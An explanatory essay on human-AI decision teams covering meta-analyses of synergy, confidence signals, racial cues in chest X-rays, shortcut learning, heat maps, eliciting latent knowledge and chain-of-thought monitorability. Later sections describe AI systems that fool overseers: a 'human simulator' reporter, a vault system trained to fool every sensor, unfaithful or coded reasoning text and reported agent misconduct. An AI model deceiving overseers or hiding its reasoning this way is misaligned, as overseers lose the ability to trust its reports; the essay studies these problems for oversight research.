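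On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended heavily on which partner was better. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

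In two of the tasks in the meta-analysis, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, but adding a person improved the result in only one. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. This is plausible, but the experiments were not designed to test it.

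In October 2026 the same researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), that covers only generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* describes a set of AI agents that find and screen papers, extract the numbers, and repeat the process as new studies appear. The agents had considered 15,495 records and included 420 papers, with 1,955 effect sizes. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

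The comparison with the better partner uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI alone. Those who did may have studied unusual tasks. Leaving out eight outlying experiments weakens the estimate to −0.20, which is still clearly negative. The two values of *g* come from different sets of experiments, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake.

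Even so, the two meta-analyses found the same overall pattern in almost entirely different studies, covering mostly different kinds of AI, which makes the pattern more credible than either one could alone.

The results behind these averages vary widely between experiments. In the update, an estimated 93 per cent of the variation in the gain over people, and 94 per cent in the comparison with the better partner, is due to something other than sampling error (a measure called I²). A hospital's own result may therefore be far from the average.

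To explain such variation, researchers look for moderators, which are features of an experiment associated with larger or smaller effects. In the 2024 analysis, combinations did worse than the better partner on tasks where people chose from fixed options (−0.27). They seemed to do better on tasks where people created something (0.19), but that estimate came from only 34 effect sizes and was not clearly above zero. In the update, people gained more from AI when the AI was the stronger partner, when it explained its answers, and when the two divided the work. Dividing the work was also associated with better results relative to the stronger partner alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory. They tested each moderator separately without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

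The automated pipeline can also make mistakes, and a paper that an agent wrongly rejects at screening never reaches the later stages. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different developer check another 30. The second model agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions made after reading the full paper, and it found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. This is reassuring, but finding no errors in 30 papers doesn't rule out errors in nearly 10 per cent of all the papers, and two models can make the same mistake.

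Even with a perfect pipeline, the evidence would have other limits. It comes only from peer-reviewed papers in English, and because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably tested now-outdated models. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. The comparison with the better partner showed no significant sign of this.

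### What makes disagreement useful

A team that only chooses between its members' answers can be right only when at least one member is right. In the knee study, both members were wrong in 83 of 1,548 cases, so perfect choices would have made the team 95 per cent accurate. In the colorectal study, both were wrong in 13 per cent of cases, which limited the team to 87 per cent. The knee team did worse than the colorectal team, even though it had more to gain.

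The errors in the knee study were also close to uncorrelated. If the radiologists and the system had erred independently, both would have been wrong about 4.7 per cent of the time, and the actual figure was 5.4 per cent. In the colorectal study, the expected figure was 6 per cent and the actual figure was 13 per cent, so the endoscopists and the system tended to fail on the same lesions. Uncorrelated errors mean a team can improve, but somebody still has to work out who is right in each case.

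#### Different information

Partners are more likely to make different mistakes if they know different things. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) offer a way to measure the value a system adds to a person's decisions. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the information it has. The system's added value is how much better this decision-maker would expect to do with both the person's decisions and the system's predictions than with the person's decisions alone.

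The researchers tested the idea with 421 people who guessed house prices from six facts about each house. Two of the facts were disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that people could make little use of them. One AI model used all six facts, and another used only the four that people understood. The researchers added noise to the first model's data so that the two models were about equally accurate. Both reduced people's errors by almost the same amount, 6.2 percentage points for the model with extra information and 6.0 for the other. When the display also highlighted the facts through which the model added to people's own judgement, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points, so people apparently needed to be shown where the extra information was.

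Guo and colleagues also applied their measure to existing data. For chest X-rays, radiologists' reports and image models each contained information about patients' blood test results that the other lacked, so combining them could improve on either alone. For deepfake videos, an AI model's predictions captured about 65 per cent of the value of all the available information, and people's judgements captured about 15 per cent. When people could see the model's predictions, their judgements captured only about 30 per cent, less than half of what the predictions captured alone.

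#### Confidence that separates right from wrong

A person choosing between two answers needs some sign of which one to trust. The system's stated confidence can be that sign if it is informative, which takes more than good calibration. Engineers usually want confidence to be well calibrated, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. But a system that is right in 66 per cent of cases and always reports 66 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence does not help the person decide which answers to reject.

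Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore distinguish calibration from sensitivity, the degree to which confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. They measure sensitivity as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a value of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

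In their experiment, 110 people watched coloured dots move down a screen and picked the most common of four colours. They then saw an AI assistant's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. Four assistants were right 66 per cent of the time and differed only in sensitivity. People's final accuracy was 67 per cent with the least sensitive assistant (0.5) and 78 per cent with the most sensitive (0.99). A fifth assistant was right only 55 per cent of the time but had a sensitivity of 0.99, and people with this assistant also reached 78 per cent.

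A rough calculation shows how such a weak assistant can be so useful. If its confidence perfectly indicated when it was right, a person could accept its answer in those 55 per cent of cases and use her own judgement in the other 45 per cent. People in that group were right 57 per cent of the time unaided, so if they did equally well on the cases the assistant got wrong, we would expect their overall accuracy to be 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57, or about 81 per cent. The weak assistant loses its advantage if the person is only guessing, because she should then accept every answer and would do best with the most accurate assistant.

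The endoscopists in the colorectal study did something similar with a real product that displayed no confidence score. They judged its confidence by how steadily it showed the same diagnosis as the video played. Where they had disagreed with the system, they switched to its diagnosis 89 per cent of the time when they thought its confidence was very high, and 28 per cent of the time when they thought it was very low. Their impressions were informative. Reverberi and colleagues found that the system was right 91 per cent of the time when the endoscopists rated its confidence "very high" and 67 per cent when they rated it "very low".

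#### Feedback

People also have to learn what a system's signals mean, and most experiments give them little chance to do so. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamines the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants did about 30 trials in one session and never found out whether they had been right. Only 10 of the papers included a condition with this feedback.

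The difference was largest where the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, combinations did worse than the better partner (−0.31). With both, they seemed to do better (0.30), although plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48. An explanation may mislead people who cannot check it and help those who can learn which explanations go with wrong answers. None of the studies assigned feedback at random (Li and Steyvers, for example, showed the correct colour after every trial), so this correlation across studies does not establish that feedback was the cause. But it is a good reason not to treat the negative averages as a fixed limit on what people and AI can do together.

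#### Division of labour

Another option is to avoid the need for overrides by assigning the person and the system the subtasks each does better. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average effect size of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School has proposed dividing radiology cases between AI and clinicians. According to a 2026 conference report, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, his team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model outperformed 78 per cent of them on one standard measure, but its advice did not improve their accuracy on average because they gave it too little weight. Advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the model was confident, and uncertain advice did harm. Rajpurkar suggests that the AI alone should read the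 cases it is confident about, and that clinicians should read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

This would prevent many harmful overrides, but it would also remove the person from cases in which the system is confidently wrong, as the recycling network was with the red battery. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often such errors occur and how many of them a clinician would have caught.

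### Costs that accuracy leaves out

Synergy is of limited use even when researchers measure it well. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that we can calculate it only once we know the correct answers, so it cannot help a doctor decide about a current patient. Two poor partners can achieve synergy and still make many mistakes together. The measure also doesn't account for the size of the gain or what it took to achieve it. In the ulcerative colitis study, the team was less than two percentage points more accurate than the doctors alone, and a clinic might reasonably ask how much of the doctors' time that gain was worth.

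Accuracy also doesn't distinguish serious mistakes from minor ones. In the knee study, the radiologists made the result less accurate, because they prevented 203 of the system's errors but introduced 249 new ones. They could still have done more good than harm if the errors they prevented were mostly missed injuries and the ones they introduced were mostly false alarms that a further examination would clear up. A prevented error would need to be, on average, about a quarter more harmful than an introduced one.

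## When the system detects what people cannot see

In the experiments on medical teams, a doctor who disagreed with the system could look at the image again, but this helps only if a person can see the evidence behind the system's answer. Some medical images contain information that a neural network can use but a specialist cannot see.

### Race in an X-ray

Radiologists have generally assumed that a chest X-ray does not show a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict race from the image alone. They used three collections of chest X-rays from a total of about 209,000 patients, with patients' self-reported race as the correct answer. They tested each network on new patients from the collection it was trained on and on the other two collections.

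They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a network gives a higher score for "Black", for example, to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient who is not Black. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The chest X-ray networks had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, even on X-rays from other collections. Networks for chest CT scans had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96, and one for mammograms had an AUC of 0.81.

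In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, judged race from 480 chest X-rays and did only marginally better than guessing. They had not practised the task, so people might improve with training. The researchers also fitted a simple classifier to the internal activity of CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays without race labels, and it scored 0.78 for Black patients on the same images.

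Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC as high as 0.97, but ophthalmologists do no better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

### The search for the cue

Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out what their networks were responding to. For each plausible cue, they either tested how well it predicted race by itself or removed it from the images. The figures below come from different collections, so they are only roughly comparable.

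| What the model had to work with | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |
| X-ray without the brightness of bone | about 0.95 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

The researchers also filtered out everything except fine detail, until the radiologists among them could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. The networks still predicted race well. In most cases, they were almost as accurate with one ninth of the image as with the whole.

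Later researchers have identified parts of the cue. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the arrangement of the pixels and counted only how many had each shade of grey. Their best model still reached an AUC of 0.77, so some of the information lies in the overall mix of light and dark. That mix depends on both the body and how the hospital takes the x-ray. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that these technical settings affect how AI recognises race, and that correcting for them reduces the tendency to miss disease in some groups.

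Hospitals take patients' X-rays in different ways. In the data behind *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), the beam passed from front to back in 76 per cent of White patients' X-rays and 69 per cent of Black patients'. Specialists in the same study looked at images in which a generative model had strengthened or weakened the features linked to a prediction of race. They described more conspicuous bones, lower collarbones and a smaller upper lung as the "Black" score rose. People can therefore see some of the cue after a computer has exaggerated it, but none of these features can be essential if the networks do nearly as well when bone brightness is removed or when they have only a ninth of the image.

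In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. They gave it images that a race classifier had confidently labelled White or Asian, and many of the differences it listed were medical devices, such as implanted ports and breathing tubes. They conclude that such by-products of treatment largely explain the classifier's success. This goes further than their evidence, because the agent lists differences between the two sets whether or not the classifier uses them. The agent also ranked the right difference first in only 47 per cent of cases on their benchmark.

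The findings differ for other kinds of image. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* traced most of the cue for race to areas outside the heart, and cropping tightly around the heart reduced accuracy almost to chance. In heart ultrasound, networks predicted race less accurately and did poorly at other hospitals, and *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* attributes their success to other characteristics that vary with race. The most likely explanation for the chest X-ray results is that the networks combine many weak signals, some from the body and some from the way hospitals work.

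A network's ability to predict race when trained to do so does not show that diagnostic networks use race to diagnose disease. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a network only to recognise diseases and then fitted a race classifier to its internal features. The classifier's AUC was 0.64, far below that of networks trained to predict race. They also cite earlier findings that diagnostic networks carried about as much racial information as a network trained on everyday photographs, and that racial differences in missed disease tended to disappear after researchers accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

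Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with radiologists on the same 666 X-rays. The model diagnosed three conditions about as well as the radiologists or better, but how often it missed disease differed more between Black and White patients than it did for the radiologists. We would expect this if the model used race as a shortcut, but other differences between the patients could also produce it.

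### Why looking again does not settle it

Suppose a model reports no pneumonia in a Black patient's X-ray, and that the patient's race lowered the score. The radiologist can look for pneumonia herself, but she cannot look for the effect of race because she does not see the features that carry it. *Reading Race* (2021), an early version of the 2022 study, warned that if a model secretly used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists could not tell from the images. This warning is too strong for diseases radiologists can see, since they would notice the missed cases. It holds where the disease is faint, where nobody rereads the negatives, or where hospitals use the model because it detects things radiologists miss.

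*People and AI See Things Differently* (Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman, 2018) proposed that designers base communication on what people and systems can both perceive. A car that detects a pedestrian with a laser sensor can draw a box around her on a screen, and the driver can look up and check. This works because the driver can see the pedestrian. A box around the racial cue in an X-ray would enclose most of the picture, and the radiologist would find nothing unusual inside it.

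### Cues that a person would reject

The recycling plant's network had the opposite fault. It relied on the red wrapper, which the operator could see but would never have accepted as evidence that a battery was a can. Researchers call such a cue spurious and a network's reliance on it shortcut learning.

For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a drain. A network can score well by detecting the drain, and then miss patients who have not been treated yet. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists other known shortcuts, including surgical ink on skin, the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, and the make of an MRI scanner. Some networks for pneumonia and Covid-19 learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, according to *AI pitfalls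 and what not to do*.

Ordinary testing often misses these faults because developers usually test on a set-aside part of their own data, which contains the same misleading cue as the rest (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) created this situation deliberately with breast MRI scans. Their networks achieved high accuracy on data that shared the cue but failed on data without it.

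### Whether heat maps reveal the cue

A radiologist who knew that the network was responding to the tube would reject its answer. A heat map is meant to show her this by colouring each part of an image according to its estimated influence on the output. In one well-known case, a heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers concluded that their network was recognising the watermark instead of the horse.

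Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested whether that inference is sound in *Feature salience* (2026). They made three training sets from 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, a faint watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures, so it was a useful cue. In the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, so it was useless. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar pictures but fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer distinguished cats from dogs.

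The researchers then used five popular methods to produce heat maps for all the networks. Every method highlighted the watermark whenever a picture had one, even for networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how strongly the heat maps marked that area, while whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training explained at most 3 per cent. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no information from the network. A person who saw the watermark highlighted would therefore have blamed sound networks as well as faulty ones. The experiment used one kind of network on an easy task, but the result agrees with earlier findings, summarised in *RoentMod* (2025), that a heat map can stay nearly the same after researchers replace a network's learned connection strengths with random ones.

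Heat maps might still help a person who combines them with other knowledge. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. Some of the networks relied on an irrelevant cue, and the researchers warned only some participants about such cues.

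Without a warning or an explanation, the median rating was 4 for both sound and faulty networks. With heat maps, it was 4 for sound networks and 3, or undecided, for faulty ones. Only one group gave faulty networks a median rating below 3. That group, whose median was 2, had received the warning and used a method that measures how much an output depends on a concept someone has named in advance. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue but are unreliable for finding an unknown one. Heat maps did even worse in their separate tests with a blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may expose unknown cues.

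Doctors have done no better with explanations of faulty models. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians on nine cases of acute respiratory failure, some with advice from deliberately biased models. About half of the clinicians also received images marked to explain the advice. The explanations for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy, and the explanations did not restore it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

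When the model is sound, heat maps seem to add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent to 87.7 per cent with AI advice and to 88.5 per cent with both advice and heat maps. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of an explanation, 31 per cent changed for the worse.

Even a perfect heat map would show only where a cue is. That is enough when the cue is a chest drain, because the radiologist recognises it. But *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* reports that heat maps have not identified the features that models use to predict sex from retinal photographs.

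### The guarded vault

If people cannot find the evidence in the image, they might ask the system what it has detected. In its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, examined when people should trust such an answer. Latent knowledge is information in a system's internal state that its outputs do not express.

The report's main example is a vault with a diamond inside. An AI system operates the vault's defences while people watch through a camera. To choose its actions, the system predicts what will happen next, so its internal state has to represent whatever affects the future, including things the camera does not show. Suppose a thief fixes a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens and takes the real one. The system's internal state registers the tampering, but the overseers see only a normal camera image and believe that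 the diamond is safe.

Suppose the developers add a second network, called a reporter, which reads the internal state and answers the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They have people watch recordings from the camera and label each one, then train the reporter to give the same answers.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that this procedure could produce either a direct translator, which reports what the system's internal state represents, or a human simulator, which reports what a person with the available evidence would believe. When the photograph is in front of the lens, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

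Labels may not separate the direct translator from the human simulator, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that people label 1,000 recordings. In 990, the camera image is accurate and they answer correctly. In the other ten, tampering fools them and they write "yes" when the diamond has gone. The direct translator matches 990 of the labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training that rewards agreement with the labels would favour the human simulator. If the developers manage to remove the ten misleading recordings, both reporters match all 990 remaining labels, and training on them would favour neither.

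The developers could also stage thefts that fool the camera and label those recordings correctly. A reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would then score lower. But a reporter that simulated a viewer who knew about the staged tricks would not, and it would still answer "yes" after a trick the developers hadn't staged.

Which reporter emerges may depend on which is easier to learn. If the system represents "the diamond is in the vault" in a simple form close to the human concept, translating may be easier than simulating a person's reasoning. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites some encouraging evidence from language models, where earlier researchers found, without using labels, internal patterns that track whether a statement is true. If the system's representation has little in common with human concepts, the human simulator could be easier to learn. The chest X-ray networks illustrate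 this worry because they use information that radiologists have no name for.

### Testing the reporters

Researchers cannot score a reporter on a deception that has fooled them too. They therefore train "quirky" models to give false answers in certain circumstances, using questions whose true answers the researchers know, and check whether a reporter can recover the truth. These models keep the correct information internally even when they answer wrongly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an early success in which linear probes recovered correct answers from models whose outputs were wrong. A linear probe is a very simple reporter that multiplies each measurement of internal activity by a weight and adds the results.

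More recently, researchers have tried other reporters. *Split Personality Training* gives a model a second persona, trained to disclose what the main one withholds. *MechELK* (2026) tests three open models more broadly, with 1,200 quirky questions and 817 that invite common misconceptions. It counts false alarms as well as successful detections, which matters because a reporter that always raised an alarm would miss nothing but be useless.

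*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three families of models trained to keep a secret, such as the user's gender. Auditors discovered the secrets more often when they had techniques for eliciting them. Some techniques used only the models' answers, while others also used their internal activity. As with the quirky models, the researchers had planted the secrets and could state them in a few words. A reporter that finds such a secret may still fail to report information that a system has learned on its own and that people have no concept for.

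People may also be able to learn what a capable model believes by asking it directly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about each case by finding the probability that best accounts for many of its responses. It then compares this with the probability the model gives when asked once. For the best models, the single reply achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the full inference. Weak models' replies were much less informative.

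This shows that the best models' statements fit the rest of their behaviour, but a human simulator could be just as consistent, so it does not show that the models are direct translators. In the vault example, a simulator could say the diamond is 99 per cent likely to be safe, advise against calling the police and recommend leaving the alarm off, all of which would match what the overseers already believed.

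Models do worse when the question is about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared language models' descriptions of their own tendencies with their measured behaviour. The descriptions were very stable, with reliability between 0.8 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but they fit other models about as well as the model that gave them. Encouraging the models to be less guarded did not restore self-knowledge. The answers did carry some information about each model, but the researchers had to learn to decode it separately for each one. An overseer who asks a model "Do you rely on chest drains?" may therefore get a consistent and plausible answer that would fit almost any model.

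*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it which kind it faces, and then, in use, asking it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were checking. In the vault example, this would mean training with one camera, then with several, and then asking for the answer that would satisfy someone who could see everything. The model has to extrapolate from the best evaluator it trained under to one that does not exist, and it might become a simulator of a better-informed human.

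Together, the experiments support using reporters to find information that people could recognise once they had it, but none shows that a reporter stays truthful when no person could have labelled the answer. Researchers also try to trace the network's computation directly, which avoids relying on what the system reports.

### Checks that do not depend on seeing the cue

An overseer who cannot see what a system detects can still check its results, most directly by comparing its answers with what later turns out to be true. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) did this for 117 chest X-ray models. The false-positive rate, the share of healthy patients flagged as ill, differed significantly by race in all of them. The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones, differed significantly in only 40. A model can rank patients about equally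 well within each group and still give one group higher scores overall, so that a single threshold causes more false alarms in that group. The audit revealed this disparity without anyone knowing which features raised the scores.

Such an audit needs correct diagnoses, a record of each patient's race and many patients. The same study found no significant racial differences in retinal images, but a gap in AUC had to be at least about 0.08 for the test to usually detect it. The chest X-ray comparisons also pooled patients from all the hospitals, so differences between hospitals may explain part of the gap in those results.

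Outcomes arrive late, and some never arrive. Suppose 100 patients have a slow-growing tumour, a model flags 80 of them, and the clinic orders further tests only for patients the model flags. The clinic's records will contain 80 confirmed tumours and no missed ones until the other 20 patients fall ill. To discover missed tumours sooner, the clinic would have to test some patients the model cleared.

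An independent sensor can give an answer in time to act. The vault's owner could put a scale under the diamond, and a doctor who doubts a reading can order a CT scan or a blood test. In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded violations that Waymo's cars had not referred to anyone. The added sensor must not fail in the same circumstances as the first. A thief who knows about the scale can leave a stone of the same weight. More sensors make deception harder. But if developers train the vault's system to keep every reading normal, a plan that fools all the sensors earns the same reward as one that protects the diamond.

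Planted test cases can expose a shortcut before it does any harm. To check her suspicion about red wrappers, the operator at the recycling plant could take 100 batteries that the network labels correctly, wrap them in red and run them through again. If the network now labels 90 of them "can", that would confirm her suspicion without a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues tested their networks in the same way. They added the irrelevant cue to images that lacked it and counted how often the output switched to the category associated with the cue. They classed a network as faulty if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time. *RoentMod* extends the approach to medicine with a generative model that makes realistic edits to chest X-rays.

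Editing images can introduce new faults. Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove racial information from X-rays by blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. On X-rays from another hospital, this lowered the diagnostic AUC from 0.742 to 0.696, and they suspected that the mask's sharp edges could become a cue. Cropping the images to a rectangle around the lungs barely affected diagnosis (0.738), but it lowered the AUC for race only from 0.62 to 0.59, so the network kept most of the racial information it had carried.

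A planted test also covers only the cues that somebody has thought of. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses an AI agent for part of this work. Its researchers split the internal activity of an X-ray model into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated collapsed lungs from other cases. They then had a language model score how likely each feature was to be irrelevant to the disease. They did not give the language model information about which images contained a drain. This method could suggest shortcuts that no radiologist had considered. But the language model has to recognise what a feature represents before it can judge it irrelevant, and a diffuse pattern of grey shades across a whole X-ray may not correspond to anything it can describe.

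## Reading a model's written reasoning

Nobody has been able to describe the cue that models use to identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray. But a language model often writes pages of ordinary prose before it answers, and anyone who knows the subject can read them. This chain of thought looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and whether an overseer can rely on it as one depends partly on how the model came to write it.

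### How a chain of thought is produced

A language model does only a limited amount of computation for each word or word fragment, but it can draw on everything it has written so far. If it writes "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", it can add them to get 17 × 24 instead of computing the whole product at once. The text serves as working memory, and when a problem is too hard to solve without it, some of the intermediate results have to appear in the text, where an overseer can see them.

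Researchers first got models to write out their reasoning by showing them worked examples, or by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. Later they had models write many attempts, kept those that ended in the right answer, and trained the models on them. Today's reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, point out that in prominent published recipes the reward depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct. Such training favours text that helps the model get the answer right, even if the argument is unsound or a person cannot follow it.

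### Four properties of the text

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications and tells it to ignore applicants' names. For one applicant, the model writes that her income is £30,000, that her rent and bills come to £26,000, and that the remaining £4,000 will not cover repayments of £5,000. It recommends refusal. The bank later submits the same application under a different name, and the model approves it.

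| Property | Question | The refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Can a person follow the text? | Yes, it is plain English |
| Valid | Does each step follow from the facts and the earlier steps? | Yes, the sums are right |
| Faithful | Does the text reflect what caused the answer? | No, the name made the difference |
| Revealing | Can a reader detect misconduct from the text? | No, it does not mention the name |

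Reasoning text can also be invalid but faithful, as when a model writes "7 × 8 = 54" and uses 54 to calculate its answer. A page of barely readable notes can still be revealing if one line refers to the applicant's name. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect what a model is doing from its chain of thought and actions. It depends most directly on whether the text is revealing.

Faithfulness is the hardest property to check, because it concerns the computation behind the words. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a text can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words do not describe that computation. Or the wording may carry a hidden code.

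Researchers add a cue to the question, such as an expert's opinion, to test whether the model wrote its reasoning afterwards to justify its answer. If the cue changes the answer, the reasoning should mention it. They also alter or delete steps and check whether the answer changes, to find out whether the model uses what it wrote. They paraphrase the text to look for a hidden code. If the model then does worse, its performance depended on something in the exact wording that an ordinary reader could not see.

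### What people make of the text

To follow a model's reasoning, a reader needs to know which steps depend on which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether 80 people with university degrees could identify these dependencies in solutions that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written to 15 simple school maths problems. The researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted one.

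Each participant answered 50 questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, and the target depended on exactly one of the four. As a hint, participants saw how the target would have begun without the sentence it depended on. They chose the right sentence 29 per cent of the time, when guessing would have scored 25 per cent. The best participant scored 48 per cent. Experience with AI, a scientific background and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

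One of the questions shows why the task was so hard. A runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence mentions the 60 metres, so it seems the obvious choice. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because removing it changed what the model wrote next. The problem itself also gave the distance, so the model still had it after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. A test that removes one sentence at a time can miss information that appears twice. The result is a good reason to distrust a reader's account of how one sentence led to the next, but it does not measure whether readers can find a wrong sum or an admission of cheating.

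*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, August 2025) suggests that text can help a model without being easy for people to follow. The researchers trained four small models to answer questions about events that overlap in time, using four kinds of text: DeepSeek-R1's raw chains of thought, summaries of these, explanations written afterwards, and correct derivations produced by an algorithm. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on the raw chains of thought. One hundred people, 25 for each kind of text, then rated the texts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as whether they could follow each step. The raw chains of thought scored lowest, at about 3.4. The algorithm's derivations scored between 4.6 and 4.9 but were among the least useful for training.

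These ratings measure how clear a text seemed, and a text can seem clear to people who miss its errors. The summaries scored much better than the raw text, which helps to explain why many products show users a summary. But the model did not use the summary to reach its answer, and users who rely on the summary have to trust that it leaves out nothing important. Even specialists may now need help understanding the raw text. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI reported on misconduct by some of its AI agents, it printed plain-language "translations" beside extracts from the agents' reasoning.

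Errors are harder to find in longer reasoning. For *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to look for errors in a long chain of thought. Some began with the model's plan and others with its key assumptions or results, while one looked for repetition as a sign of trouble. Several lost track when the model corrected itself or returned to an earlier idea, because they could no longer connect conclusions to premises. Users checked individual claims by searching the web or relying on what they already knew.

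The researchers then built a tool that flags doubtful steps and draws the links between them. The 16 people who tried it rated it highly, but the study did not measure whether they found more errors with it than by reading the plain text. One of them, a mathematics student who knew little about AI, traced a wrong answer through 97 steps to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from a digit without reducing it. Another, a machine learning student examining an answer about baseball statistics, noticed that the model had first given a figure with the words "I'm not sure" and later used it as fact. He could see this without knowing the correct figure.

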